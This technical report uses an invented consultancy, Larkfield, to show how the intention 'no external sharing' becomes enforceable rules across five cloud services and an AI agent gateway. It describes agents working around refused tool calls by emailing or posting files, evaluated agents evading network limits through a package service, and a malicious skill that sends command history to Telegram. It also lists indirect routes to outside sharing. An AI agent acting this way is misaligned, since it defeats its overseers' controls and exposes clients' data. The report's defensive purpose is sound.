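# Turning a safety intention such as "no external sharing" into consistent rules across different APIs

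## Intentions, operations and rules

Organisations often state their security requirements in ordinary language. A typical example is "no external sharing", which means that staff should not let people outside the organisation see its files, messages or code. Employees can apply this requirement to cases nobody mentioned because they know its purpose, but software cannot enforce it in that form. Each online service has its own permission model, a scheme of users, roles, defaults and conditions for deciding who may do what, so someone has to restate the requirement in the terms of every service the organisation uses.

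In this report, an intention is what a person wants to be true of outcomes, stated without reference to any particular service. A rule is a machine-checked statement that allows or refuses particular operations under stated conditions. The hard part is turning an intention into rules that have the same effect on every service, and noticing when they no longer do.

### One sentence, five sets of rules

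The example throughout is Larkfield, an invented engineering consultancy with 200 staff. It keeps client documents in Google Drive, uses Microsoft 365 for mail and spreadsheets, uses Slack for chat, stores code in GitHub and keeps large data files in Amazon S3, a storage service that groups files into containers called buckets. Larkfield also runs one AI agent connected to all five services. Staff give the agent requests such as "put last month's test results into the client report and tell the team when it's done".

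The director writes "no external sharing" into the staff handbook and the agent's instructions. An administrator then has to enforce it, and starts with a list like this one.

| Service | What the rules have to refuse |
|---|---|
| Google Drive | Giving an outside person, an outside group, another organisation or the whole public access to a file |
| Microsoft 365 | Creating a link that opens a file without a sign-in, or a link for named outsiders |
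| Slack | Inviting a guest into a channel, or connecting a channel to another company |
| GitHub | Making a private repository public, or adding an outside collaborator |
| Amazon S3 | Opening a bucket to the public or to another customer's account |

The rows have almost no terms in common, and the list is an incomplete first attempt. It also depends on everyone agreeing on what "external" and "sharing" cover, and they may not.

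### APIs, operations and access tokens

Programs use these services through an application programming interface, or API, rather than the windows and buttons that people use. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines an API as a collection of commands or endpoints through which two pieces of software communicate. An operation is one thing a program can ask an API to do, and an endpoint is the address where the API offers it.

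Web APIs have a more exact convention. In *OpenAPI Specification v3.1.1*, Miller, Andrews and colleagues set out a standard format for describing an API, so that people and programs can find out what it does without reading its source code. An operation in that format corresponds to one method (a verb such as "get", "post" or "delete") on one path, as Speakeasy's *The Operation Object in OpenAPI* explains. Reading the list of people who can open a file and adding a person to that list are therefore separate operations, even where both use the same path. A program usually sends arguments with its request to specify details such as which file and which person.

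Sharing a Google Drive file means creating a "permission" on it. Google's *REST Resource* page for permissions lists four types of recipient: a user, a group, a domain (everyone at a named organisation) or anyone. In Microsoft 365, a program can instead request a sharing link through the createLink operation, using an argument to set the audience. An "anonymous" link works for anyone who has it, an "organization" link works only for people who sign in as members of the organisation, and a "users" link works only for chosen people, who Microsoft notes may be inside or outside the organisation.

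Before an API carries out an operation, it checks that the program has permission to request it. Most workplace services use the OAuth standard for this. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes an access token as a string that represents an authorisation, valid for a specific range of access and a limited time. A scope is a named set of operations that the token allows its holder to perform. The standard specifies how a program writes a list of scopes, but each provider chooses the scope names and the operations they cover.

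Withholding a scope is not a neat way to enforce "no external sharing", because the scopes that allow sharing also allow other file operations. According to Microsoft's *New-MgDriveItemLink* page, Files.ReadWrite is the least privileged permission that lets a program create a sharing link on behalf of a signed-in employee. For Drive, Google accepts either of two scopes, "drive" and "drive.file", when a program creates a permission. None of these scopes has "sharing" in its name. If Larkfield gives its agent Files.ReadWrite so that it can save a spreadsheet, the agent can also publish the spreadsheet. Allowing the first and blocking the second requires a finer check than the scope.

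### Tool calls and gateways

In *Normalized API for AI Agents Calling Tools (N-ACT)*, a draft proposal for an internet standard, Rosenberg and White (2025) divide an AI agent into a language model and ordinary software they call the executor. The model only produces text. When that text is a request to run a named operation with given arguments (a tool call), the executor runs the operation, often by calling an API, and passes the result back to the model.

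The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common way for AI applications to discover and call such tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Under the protocol a program known as a server offers a set of tools. As the specification from Model Context Protocol lays out, the agent's software sends the request "tools/list" to learn what is on offer, and gets back each tool's name and a schema of the arguments it expects, usually with a description in plain language. It then sends "tools/call" to use one. Stripped of its technical wrapping, a call from Larkfield's agent might look like this:

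```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "create_sharing_link",
            "arguments": {"item": "client-costs.xlsx",
                          "scope": "anonymous"}}}
```

A single tool can perform several operations. Rosenberg and White recommend putting a layer of conventional software over existing APIs, so that one simple tool makes several API calls in the background. This reduces the model's mistakes, but a tool called "publish_report" could then upload a file and create a public link to it, while the person writing the rules sees only one harmless-looking name.

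A gateway is a program between an agent and its tools that checks each tool call before passing it on. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post about one commercial gateway, argues for checking at this point because a model cannot affect the outside world directly, so every action has to pass through the software that invokes the tools. The July 2026 version of MCP puts the tool's name in a header, a field sent ahead of a web request's main content, so a gateway can identify the tool without reading that content.

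The tool's name is often not enough to determine whether a call breaks the rule. If the call above had "organization" in place of "anonymous", it would give Larkfield's own staff a link and break no rule. A gateway has to check the arguments to distinguish the two calls. The protocol lets a tool's developer copy chosen arguments into headers as well, if they are simple values such as a word or a whole number. Otherwise the gateway must read the body of the message.

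### Reading one rule

Gateways and other programs that enforce rules commonly leave the decision to a policy engine, a program that compares a description of a request with a set of rules and returns an answer. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine, returns decisions and leaves the calling software to enforce them. The rules are policy as code, meaning access rules written as program text that people can version, test and enforce automatically.

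Even a plain requirement gets longer when someone writes it as code. One of Open Policy Agent's own examples begins with a requirement in English that servers reachable from the internet must not offer an insecure protocol. The requirement doesn't define "reachable from the internet", so the code has to trace each server to its ports and each port to its network, then look up whether that network is public.

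Cedar is an open-source rule language from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The following Cedar rule would refuse the tool call shown earlier.

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"create_sharing_link",
    resource
)
when {
    context.input.scope == "anonymous"
};
```

The first word sets the effect, which in Cedar is either "permit" or "forbid". The next line covers the principal, which is whoever makes the request. It has no restriction, so the rule applies to every employee and to the agent. The third line limits the rule to one action. "Resource" is the thing acted on, which here can be any file. The "when" clause requires the request's "scope" argument to equal "anonymous". If everything matches, Cedar refuses the request.

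Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. With no rules, it refuses every request, which is known as default deny. Larkfield therefore needs "permit" rules as well as "forbid" rules, or its agent could do nothing.

The rule has two gaps. It allows a "users" link even when the chosen people work elsewhere. Less obviously, it can fail when a call omits the argument, because Microsoft then creates the organisation's default type of link, which could be anonymous. According to Cedar's *Policy examples*, the engine ignores a rule whose condition mentions a missing attribute. Ignoring a "permit" rule makes the system more likely to refuse the action, but ignoring a "forbid" rule lets the link go out if a broader "permit" covers the action.

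Larkfield could close both holes by refusing every link unless the argument is explicitly set to "organization". But that rule would also refuse a link addressed to two named colleagues, which the intention allows.

### Coverage and over-blocking

That trade-off needs a measure. Let F be the set of operations that can break the intention, and B the set of operations that the rules block. Coverage is the share of F that the rules stop:

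coverage = |F ∩ B| / |F|

The vertical bars mean "the number of items in", and F ∩ B is the set of operations in both F and B. Over-blocked operations are those in B but not in F, which the rules block although the intention permits them.

Suppose F contains 40 operations across Larkfield's five services, and the rules block 30 of them along with 5 harmless ones. B then contains 35 operations, coverage is 30/40, or 75%, and over-blocking is 5 operations. The rules still allow the other 10 operations in F, each of which breaks the intention. Coverage and over-blocking need to be read together, because rules that blocked every operation would have 100% coverage but would also stop the firm from working.

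Counting whole operations is a simplification. Creating a permission on a Drive file is the same operation whether the recipient is a colleague, which is harmless, or a competitor, which is a breach. A rule based only on the operation has to block both or allow both, so it either over-blocks or loses coverage. The exact unit is an operation together with its arguments. Since the possible arguments are endless (every email address is one), in practice an administrator counts kinds of case, such as "create a permission for an address outside the firm". When this report discusses coverage below, "operation" means a case of this kind.

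The formula gives a rarely used setting the same weight as a button everyone uses, so a result of 75% does not mean that three quarters of the risk is gone.

### How coverage is lost

An operation can be missing from the list. Larkfield's administrator might search the five APIs for operations whose names contain "share", "link" or "permission" and write careful rules for all of them, but that search would miss sending a spreadsheet to a client as an email attachment. An incomplete list also inflates the coverage score. If the administrator found only 32 of the 40 operations and blocked 30 of those 32, Larkfield would calculate its coverage as 94% when it was actually 75%.

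The same word can mean different things at different providers, which is one form of semantic drift. For Google administrators, "external sharing" is the name of a setting. Google's *Manage external sharing for your organization*, in a version archived in 2023, applies that setting to items stored in Drive. An administrator who turned it off could reasonably report that external sharing was off, even though nothing had changed in Slack, GitHub or S3. The meaning of "scope" also varies. In OAuth it is a bundle of operations, in Microsoft's createLink it is the audience of a link, and in Cedar's documentation it is the opening part of a rule, which covers the principal, action and resource. From here on, this report uses "scope" only in the OAuth sense.

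A rule can become inadequate after someone has written it. Providers add and alter operations, some of them often. The MCP specification explicitly allows a server's set of tools to change over time, and a "forbid" rule that names one tool has no effect on a new tool that does the same thing. Changes inside the firm can also cause problems. Cedar's documentation warns against identifying people by reusable names, because if an employee called Jane leaves and a new Jane gets the same user name, the new Jane inherits everything the old rules granted, even though no rule has changed.

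Administrators tolerated these problems before AI agents, but agents make the losses matter more, partly because of the number of services involved. Rosenberg and White describe companies with dozens or even hundreds of systems whose APIs an agent might need, and each system adds another permission model to get right. An agent can also make a string of calls in a few seconds that would take an employee an afternoon, which leaves little time for anyone to notice a mistake.

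Agents also work around obstacles and, in the words of the AWS post, "find multiple ways to solve problems". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, notes that enforceable rules normally cover a well-defined set of actions, whereas agents combine tools as they go and produce sequences that nobody listed beforehand. The paper also discusses an incident in which agents under evaluation, with no outside attacker directing them, used a shared software-package service to get round limits on their network access.

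An employee whose sharing link fails will probably ask the IT department about it. Larkfield's agent, trying to get a report to a client, may instead attach the file to an email or post it in a Slack channel that has guests. The refusal can even help the agent find a workaround, because MCP recommends that applications show a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct itself and try again.

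An agent that picks one of the 40 operations at random has a 25% chance of hitting one of the ten gaps. If it tries up to three different operations, its chance of getting through is 1 − (30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38), or about 59%. With up to five, it is about 78%. These are rough estimates rather than predictions, because real agents don't choose at random and many would stop at the first refusal. But they show that how well the same rules, with the same 75% coverage, prevent a breach depends heavily on how many operations the agent tries.

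## Writing the intention so that it can be tested

Larkfield's 75% coverage figure is based on the assumption that everyone agreed which 40 operations could break "no external sharing", but sensible people at the firm could easily disagree. If the agent posts a summary of a client's test results in a Slack channel that includes a guest, the administrator may see no breach because no file has left the firm, while the project manager who promised the client confidentiality would see an obvious one. The director, who owns the intention, has to settle such questions before anyone can call a rule right or wrong.

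### The decisions inside "no external sharing"

Microsoft records two facts that help determine whether a user is "external": where the user's account comes from and how much access the user has. The combinations are internal members (mostly employees), internal guests, external members and external guests. An external member signs in with an outside account but has a member's access, which is common where one organisation runs several separate Microsoft directories. If Larkfield owned a small surveying company with its own directory, the surveyors could be external members of Larkfield's directory, and neither fact would settle whether they should be allowed to read a client's file. Contractors cause the opposite problem, because every service can classify a contractor with a Larkfield email address as staff, even after the contract ends.

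Google can show an "External" label on Drive files that people outside the organisation can open. The label doesn't appear when a group owned by the organisation has access, even if the group has outside members, so an administrator who counted labels would miss those files.

If an outside AI vendor runs the model behind Larkfield's agent, the vendor's servers receive the text of every file the agent reads. Either the vendor counts as an outsider and the agent breaks the intention whenever it works on a client document, or the vendor is an exception and someone should write down the terms.

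"Sharing" could mean giving access to a file, sending a link, attaching a copy or repeating what the file contains. A calendar invitation titled "Harbour bridge: failed weld tests" and sent to a supplier reveals a client's secret without including a file. The director has to choose between protecting files and protecting the information in them. Protecting information is closer to what most directors would want, but it is harder to enforce because someone has to track data from one service to another.

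Whoever writes the intention also needs to decide whether outsiders keep the access they already have. When an administrator turns external sharing off in Drive, outside people lose access to everything staff had shared with them. The change can take up to 24 hours, and Google warns that the old and new settings may both apply intermittently in the meantime. In SharePoint and OneDrive, the file stores in Microsoft 365, guests typically lose access within an hour, but Microsoft notes that they regain it if someone turns sharing back on. Microsoft also offers a middle setting, "Existing guests", which lets staff share new files with guests already in the directory, although its name may suggest that it only preserves old access.

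Larkfield needs exceptions because it sells reports to clients, and exceptions are easy to write ambiguously. *AutoCedar* (2026), a paper on software that produces Cedar rules, gives the example "The producer may also download any track". This could let a producer who isn't in the band download tracks, or it could restrict an existing permission for band members to those who are also producers. "Also" favours the first reading, but a sentence that determines who can read client files shouldn't rely on that word alone.

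### Actions and results

The most direct way to write the intention down is as a statement about actions, such as "do not call the share operation". The alternative is a statement about results:

> After any operation, nobody outside set O can read data in class D, except under E.

O is the set of insiders, D is the protected data and E is the list of exceptions, so the director's decisions fill in the three letters. In symbols, with a "state" meaning all the files, memberships and settings at one moment:

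canRead(p, d, s) ⇒ (p, d) ∈ E, for every person p ∉ O, every item d ∈ D and every state s that the services can reach

Suppose Slack added an operation that published a channel as a web page. The action statement would not cover it. The result statement would already forbid using it on a channel with protected messages, but no rule would block the call until someone noticed the operation and wrote one. They could do so without asking the director again what the firm wants.

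The result statement also covers breaches that involve no sharing operation. An employee might add an outsider to a group that can already open a folder. A contractor can also move outside O when their contract expires, without any API call, so "at all times" is safer wording than "after any operation".

A result statement is therefore harder to enforce than a rule about actions. To apply "do not call the share operation", a gateway needs only the name of the call and perhaps its arguments. To apply the result statement directly, it needs a current list of insiders, a label on each piece of data, the existing permissions and a prediction of what the call will change. Before adding someone to a group, for instance, it must look up every file that the group can open. Where prediction is impractical, the firm can check afterwards who can read what, but this finds breaches without preventing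 them. In practice, engineers write rules about actions and use the result statement to judge whether those rules are adequate.

The formula depends on whether the intention covers existing access. As written, it does, so a former client's continued access to an old folder is a breach from the first day. A weaker version requires only that anyone who can read an item after an operation, but couldn't before, belong to O or fall under E. It would let the former client keep access indefinitely.

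Network engineers make a similar distinction. Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues (2022) define intent in *Intent-Based Networking* (RFC 9315) as goals and outcomes that a user declares without specifying how to achieve them. For example, keeping one region's traffic out of a second region, unless that is its destination, is an intent, whereas "Deny traffic to prefix P1 unless it is traffic from prefix P2" is an access rule (a prefix is a block of network addresses). By the same definition, "do not call the share operation" is also a rule.

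The same document treats the user's first wording as a draft. The system proposes a more exact version and asks the user about whatever it can't work out, until they arrive at a valid statement. It then uses that statement as the single reference and keeps comparing it with the network's observed behaviour, because later configuration changes can cause "intent drift", where a system gradually stops meeting the intent. Larkfield can do the same by storing the result statement separately from its five sets of rules and regularly comparing it with who can actually read what.

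The parallel has limits. Clemm and colleagues describe what such a system should do but don't measure whether any system does it. In one of their examples of intent, the system must take extra measurements whenever "significant" fluctuations occur, and it has to interpret that word itself. If it guesses wrong, it collects some unnecessary data, whereas Larkfield could lose a client if a system misinterprets "external".

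### When a text and its rules agree

With a written statement and a set of rules in hand, it is possible to say what a perfect match would be. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a criterion called mutual entailment: the natural-language text N and the formal policy P must agree on every authorisation decision, in every state that the deployment can reach. For any request r in state s:

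N allows r in s ⇔ P allows r in s

The rules have lost coverage if P allows a request that N forbids, and they over-block if P refuses a request that N allows.

Nobody can check this criterion directly. The paper's reason is that natural language is ambiguous at every level, so N has no fixed set of answers to compare with P's. A program that decides whether N allows a request has to interpret N, which makes the check probabilistic. This would be true even if Larkfield's services had only ten possible states, so faster computers wouldn't help.

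The paper suggests three ways to relax the criterion, which it describes as open research problems. The first is to fix the vocabulary in advance, including which data count as sensitive and which sites count as trusted, because "agreement" has no definite meaning until then. The second is to restrict the form of the text or the policy to make checks more reliable. The third is to require any translator to come with a limit on how far its rules can depart from the text, and to handle changes to the text as the agent's task develops.

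A firm can do a modest amount of this by hand. Defining O, D and E fixes part of the vocabulary, and using one sentence pattern restricts the form. People can also decide in advance what N means for a few concrete cases, and anyone can then check exactly whether P's answers match theirs. These cases are only a sample of the criterion. If the rules gave the wrong answer in one kind of situation out of ten, twelve cases picked at random would all miss the fault 28% of the time (0.9¹²), so the firm should choose cases from situations where errors are likely.

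### Twelve cases and two judges

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draft the result statement.
2. Write about a dozen concrete cases, some permitted and some forbidden.
3. Have two people judge every case separately, using only the text, and answer "permitted", "forbidden" or "unclear".
4. Rewrite the text wherever they disagree or find it unclear, with the owner deciding what the answer should be.

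The judges work separately because people overestimate how obvious their own reading is. David Turner made an online game that gives players the rule "no vehicles in the park" and asks whether various things break it. *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed* reports that 36,902 people produced 9,432 different sets of answers. A popular comment called the answers "crystal-clear", but only 11.7% of players gave the same answers as that commenter, even though that set was the most common. Another commenter suggested that a better test of clarity is whether different people produce the same answers.

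Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turn that test into a number. They ask each reader whether a policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A reader who says it permits the case scores 1, one who says it prohibits the case scores 0, and one who says it does neither scores ½. If x is the average over all readers, the disagreement on that case is:

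d = 4x(1 − x)

The policy's ambiguity is the average of d over all the cases. If two readers disagree outright, x is ½ and d is 1, the maximum. If both answer "neither", d is also 1. The readers agree, but the text doesn't settle the case, so it needs rewriting just as much.

Asking a chatbot whether the text is clear is a poor substitute. In the same study, a language model's direct ratings of vagueness correlated only weakly with how much people disagreed about 20 university speech policies. Simulating varied readers and having them judge concrete cases did better, with a moderate correlation of 0.48. For policies written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the direct ratings nearly reversed the correct order. The simulated readers ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, so newer models may do better.

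The study's method for finding hard cases is useful even without a simulation. The method is to compare two versions of a policy and find a situation that complies with one but violates the other. For Larkfield, this comparison identifies the Slack summary, which complies with a version that protects files but violates one that protects information.

Larkfield's first draft reads "At all times, nobody outside Larkfield can read Larkfield's data, except clients reading their own reports". The administrator and a project manager judge twelve cases without conferring, and the director then decides each one.

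| Case | Administrator | Project manager | Director's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent creates a link to the client costs spreadsheet that works without a sign-in | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An engineer gives a colleague access to a private GitHub repository | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| The agent emails a client that client's finished report | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
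| The agent emails a client a draft report still in review | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden until the firm issues the report |
| A contractor opens files for her current project | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted for that project only |
| The contractor opens them a week after her contract ends | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A surveyor at Larkfield's subsidiary opens a client file | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
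| The agent summarises one client's results in a Slack channel with a guest from another client | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A supplier gets a calendar invitation titled "Harbour bridge: failed weld tests" | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A former client can still open a Drive folder from 2023 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden, and the administrator removes the access |
| The AI vendor's servers process a client file for the agent | Unclear | Unclear | Permitted if the contract bars keeping or reusing the data |
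| An engineer puts the firm's brochure in a public S3 bucket | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted once a manager marks it public |

The judges disagree on six cases and both find a seventh unclear, so the draft scores 7/12, or 0.58. The number is good only for comparing drafts on the same cases with the same judges. The rows themselves are more useful, because each disagreement points to a missing definition. The second draft keeps the sentence pattern and spells out the letters:

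- **O:** people with a current employment contract at Larkfield or its subsidiary.
- **D:** every file, message, dataset and piece of code the firm holds, including copies, summaries and titles that reveal the contents, unless a manager has marked the item public.
- **E:** a client may read reports that Larkfield has issued to it; a contractor may read files for a project named in a current contract; the AI vendor may process data for the agent under a contract that bars keeping or reusing it.

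There is some evidence that this kind of rewriting works. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues took five rules that readers applied inconsistently from Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and had a language model revise them. They measured disagreement as entropy, which is zero when all readers agree. On 5,000 chatbot conversations not used in the rewriting, average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. All twelve readers were one model following different instructions on how to interpret a rule, so human readers might not agree as closely. Larkfield's judges should also try the second draft on some new cases, since a draft can easily fit the twelve cases that prompted it but not others.

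Agreement doesn't prove that the text is what its owner wanted, as He and colleagues acknowledge. One of their revisions changed a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture into a duty not to "promote or condone" it, which is easier to judge but less demanding. The two judges at Larkfield could agree perfectly on a rule that banned all email to clients. The director therefore fills in the last column.

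That column then serves as the acceptance test for the rules on all five services, whatever terms each provider uses. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar use of examples in a system where language models turn company policy into code. The system generates examples of compliance and violation for each policy item. These help people review its interpretation of the policy and later become tests of the code. Larkfield's administrator will eventually run the twelve cases against the live services.

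### Cases that stay in dispute

A sceptic could say that the second draft only replaces one vague term with another. People will disagree about "titles that reveal the contents" just as they did about "sharing", and any definition of "reveal" will add more words to argue about. The park game seems to support this, since thousands of people couldn't agree on how to apply a five-word rule about vehicles.

 

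The game overstates the problem, though, because it counts two people as disagreeing if they differ on a single question. If two judges had a 95% chance of agreeing on each of twelve independent cases, they would agree on all twelve only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). The second and third most common sets of answers in the game, which together accounted for 15% of players, differed only on whether a broken wartime tank in a memorial violated the rule. A firm can enforce the rule in the many cases people agree on while it debates cases like the tank.

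For the rest, the rules can hold the call and ask a person instead of allowing or refusing it. *QuadSentinel* (2025) gives an example using the policy "Do not delete critical system files". An agent tries to delete a temporary log file, and the software wrongly classes the file as critical. A second automated check overrides that classification and allows the deletion. A human expert later reviews the record and replaces the question "Is the file critical to system operation?" with a test of whether the file is in one of two named system folders. The new test is far easier to apply, but it would treat a vital file stored anywhere else as harmless. A person who settles a dispute can therefore make a rule cover fewer cases, and should rerun the older cases after every change.

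Each decision can become a new row in the table, so Larkfield's director would have to decide only once whether a project's name in a calendar title reveals too much. Courts similarly follow earlier rulings, which He and colleagues describe as one way that legal systems limit the discretion a vague law leaves to judges.

Sending cases to a person works only if the software can recognise them. It can hold a call when the recipient is on no list or the file has no label, but it won't hold one that a rule allows by mistake. The person can also make mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts human operators as a weak link in any security design, partly because a user may approve a permission prompt without understanding it. Volume makes that more likely. If Larkfield's agent made 500 calls a day involving protected data and 2% of them were unclear, someone would have a manageable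 ten questions to answer. At 20% there would be a hundred, and the person would probably start to approve them unread.

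## Listing the operations that could break the intention

Larkfield's second draft specifies who may read what, but the software that enforces it can only allow or refuse operations, so the administrator must identify which operations on the five services could let an outsider read protected data. These operations make up the set F in the coverage formula, and no provider publishes a list of them. Providers organize their documentation by product and object, and an operation on a "revision" or an "inbox rule" can expose a file as fully as one on a "permission".

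### Where to find the operations

The most complete starting point is the machine-readable description that a provider publishes of its API. GitHub and Microsoft publish theirs in the OpenAPI format, while Google and Amazon use their own formats. A short script can turn any of these into a spreadsheet with one row for each operation and its arguments. A provider may have more than one API for the same data, so the administrator needs the descriptions of all of them. GitHub has two, for example, and SharePoint has an older API alongside Microsoft's main one.

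Permission tables show which scope or permission each operation requires. The administrator can use them to find operations that none of the agent's access tokens allow, and remove those from the agent's list, though not from the list for staff. Amazon's table also sorts actions into categories. Changing who can open an S3 bucket is listed under "permissions management", but setting up replication, which can copy every new file to another customer's bucket, is listed under "write".

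Audit logs show what people and programs have done, so they can reveal an old integration everyone had forgotten. They are little help in finding operations that nobody has used yet, and they have gaps. Amazon's log omits reads and writes of individual S3 files unless the customer turns that option on, and Slack offers its audit log API only on enterprise plans.

The agent's tools need their own list, because one tool can perform several API operations. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to split its reply to "tools/list" into pages, so a script that reads only one page may miss most of the tools. A server may also return different tools depending on the credentials in the request. The request should use the agent's own credentials, because an administrator's read-only token could miss tools that the agent's broader token would reveal. Each row should also record the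 server, because two servers can both offer a tool called "search".

A list of named tools doesn't cover everything an agent can do. A tool that runs shell commands can perform any operation allowed by the tokens it can access. People also extend agents with "skills", which are bundles of instructions and scripts. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill meant to chart a user's working sessions from local records. Its instructions also tell the agent to send the report, along with traces of the user's command history, to an outside recipient on Telegram. A reply to "tools/list" would show none of this, so the administrator has to read the skills as well.

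### Sorting operations by effect

The result statement gives the question to ask about every row: could this call let someone outside O read something in D, now or later, without an exception in E? Answering this for hundreds of operations is slow, so reviewers may be tempted to search the operations' names for suspicious words instead.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, give some idea of how much that shortcut can miss. They looked for MCP tools that could do lasting harm by deleting data, sending messages, moving money or running commands. Their program searched source code for verbs such as "delete" and "send", and also used warnings in descriptions, developers' labels and confirmation steps. In 40 code repositories whose tools they listed in full, it flagged only 54 of 319 harmful tools, or 17%. It never found 131 of the others, often because developers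 had registered them in unusual ways, and it found the remaining 134 but didn't flag them. A live "tools/list" request should find most of the 131, but it wouldn't help flag the 134.

Sharing is harder to spot by name than deletion because many operations give access indirectly, such as adding someone to a group. GitHub's operation for updating a repository can correct a typo in its description or make all its code public, depending on the arguments. A snapshot (a saved copy of a disk or database) has its own access settings, so someone can share it with another company without changing the original. Other operations set up a continuing flow of data. A mail rule can forward every new message, and a webhook sends a notice to a chosen web address whenever something happens in a service.

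The following table describes common routes to external sharing in general terms. It leaves out operations whose names make the sharing obvious, such as creating a permission or a sharing link.

| Service | Gives an outsider access | Creates a link or public page | Sends or copies data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | Adding an outsider to a group; moving a file into a folder that outsiders can open | Publishing a version of a document to the web | Copying a file into a folder that outsiders can open |
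| Microsoft 365 | Adding a guest to a group or team | Fetching a file's details, which can include a temporary download link that needs no sign-in | Creating an inbox rule that forwards mail; sending an attachment |
| Slack | Adding an existing guest to another channel | Creating a public address for an uploaded file | Posting in a channel that has guests; sending message events to an outside app |
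| GitHub | Adding an access key that an outsider holds | Changing a repository's visibility; publishing a website from a private repository | Adding a webhook; transferring a repository to another owner |
| Amazon S3 | Changing the policy on a bucket or access point | Signing a temporary download link | Replicating files to another customer's bucket |

Signed links in S3 are particularly hard to cover because a program creates them on its own computer, by signing a web address with its credentials, without contacting Amazon. There is no "create link" operation to block, and nothing appears in Amazon's log until someone uses the link. The administrator has to list the operation that the link will perform, which is an ordinary file read.

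When the documentation leaves an operation's effect unclear, a trial can often settle it. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) classify tools using four levels of evidence: the description, the tool's requests to the operating system, its observed effects in a mock run, and its source code. They tested the system on 16 tools, half of them malicious versions of real tools with unchanged descriptions. Their best set of rules used everything except the source code and judged 14 tools correctly. Adding the source code exposed more risky behaviour but also made the rules refuse more harmless tools. Sixteen tools are too few to give a reliable accuracy figure, but the descriptions alone could not have distinguished the malicious versions from the real tools.

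Larkfield can't inspect Google's source code, but its administrator can create a dummy file, run one operation on it, and then try to open the file from an account outside the firm. This test won't reveal a delayed effect. A forwarding rule, for example, exposes nothing until the next email arrives, so the test has to include that email.

### What Android researchers found

Android is the best-studied case of outsiders reconstructing such a list. An Android app needs a permission for certain operations, such as reading the phone's location, but Google's documentation has never fully listed which operations need which permission. App developers who guess wrong either request too much access or write apps that crash.

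*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) presented an early map of Android's permission checks. Its tool, Stowaway, called Android's operations with generated inputs and recorded the checks that followed. It found checks on 1,259 operations in Android 2.2, while the official documentation gave requirements for 78. Testing finds only the checks it triggers, so *PScout* (Au, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) analysed Android's source code to find every operation that could lead to a permission check. This covered more of the system but produced false matches, because a path in the code may never run. *On Demystifying the Android Application Framework* (Backes, Bugiel and colleagues, 2016) reduced these errors with Axplorer, which modelled how the parts of Android pass messages to one another.

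These maps are now mainly of historical interest. The survey *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) lists PScout's map as covering Android versions 2.2.3 to 5.1. *Bamboo* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent successor, built around a small language model from 2024. It extracts the methods from Android's source code and prompts the model to judge each one in two roles, one looking for explicit signs of a permission and the other inferring a requirement from what the code does. For selected operations, a model then writes a small test app to check whether Android refuses the call. Analysing one version of Android took about 25 hours and cost $50.

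For Android 15, Bamboo identified 3,265 operations that need a permission. Google marked 1,076 in its source code and 165 in the standard format in its web documentation. The web documentation covers more than those 165, because some pages mention a permission only in running text. The 3,265 may include mistakes, since Hu and colleagues tested only some of the operations. Even so, a firm that relied on the official markings alone would probably have missed much of the list.

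A complete map would still not show whether every route to the same resource had equal protection. *Kratos* (Shao, Ott et al., 2016) compared the security checks on different paths to the same sensitive operation and found 14 cases in which an app could avoid a strict check by taking a path with a weaker one. Simple comparisons can raise false alarms because programmers write equivalent checks in different ways. *AceDroid* (Aafer, Huang et al., 2018) therefore translated the checks into a common form before comparing them. It examined 12 versions of Android, including ones that phone makers had modified, and found inconsistencies that let apps record keystrokes or send premium-rate text messages.

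Larkfield's five services could have the same fault, so the administrator should group the finished list by the data at risk. Under "client files in Drive", for instance, the list would show direct permissions, group membership, folder moves and web publishing side by side. The administrator could then easily notice if the rules check the recipient's address on direct permissions but check nothing when someone joins a group.

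### Labels on MCP tools

MCP lets developers label their tools with annotations, which seem to offer a ready-made way to sort them by effect. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post explains these annotations. Three are relevant here, and a fourth concerns whether a call is safe to repeat.

| Label | Meaning when true | Value to assume if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't change anything | False |
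| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy or overwrite something, as opposed to only adding | True |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities | True |

Even an accurate label can be misleading about sharing. Adding a competitor to a Drive folder destroys nothing, so a developer could correctly set "destructiveHint" to false. A tool that fetches a file's details from Microsoft 365 is read-only, even if its reply contains a download link that works without a sign-in. "openWorldHint" is closer to what Larkfield needs, but "external" can mean outside the company network or outside the local machine, depending on where the server runs. OpenAI's plugin rules are more specific and require the label on tools that create publicly visible content.

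The protocol also can't check whether a label is true. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the specification requires client software to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The designers compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

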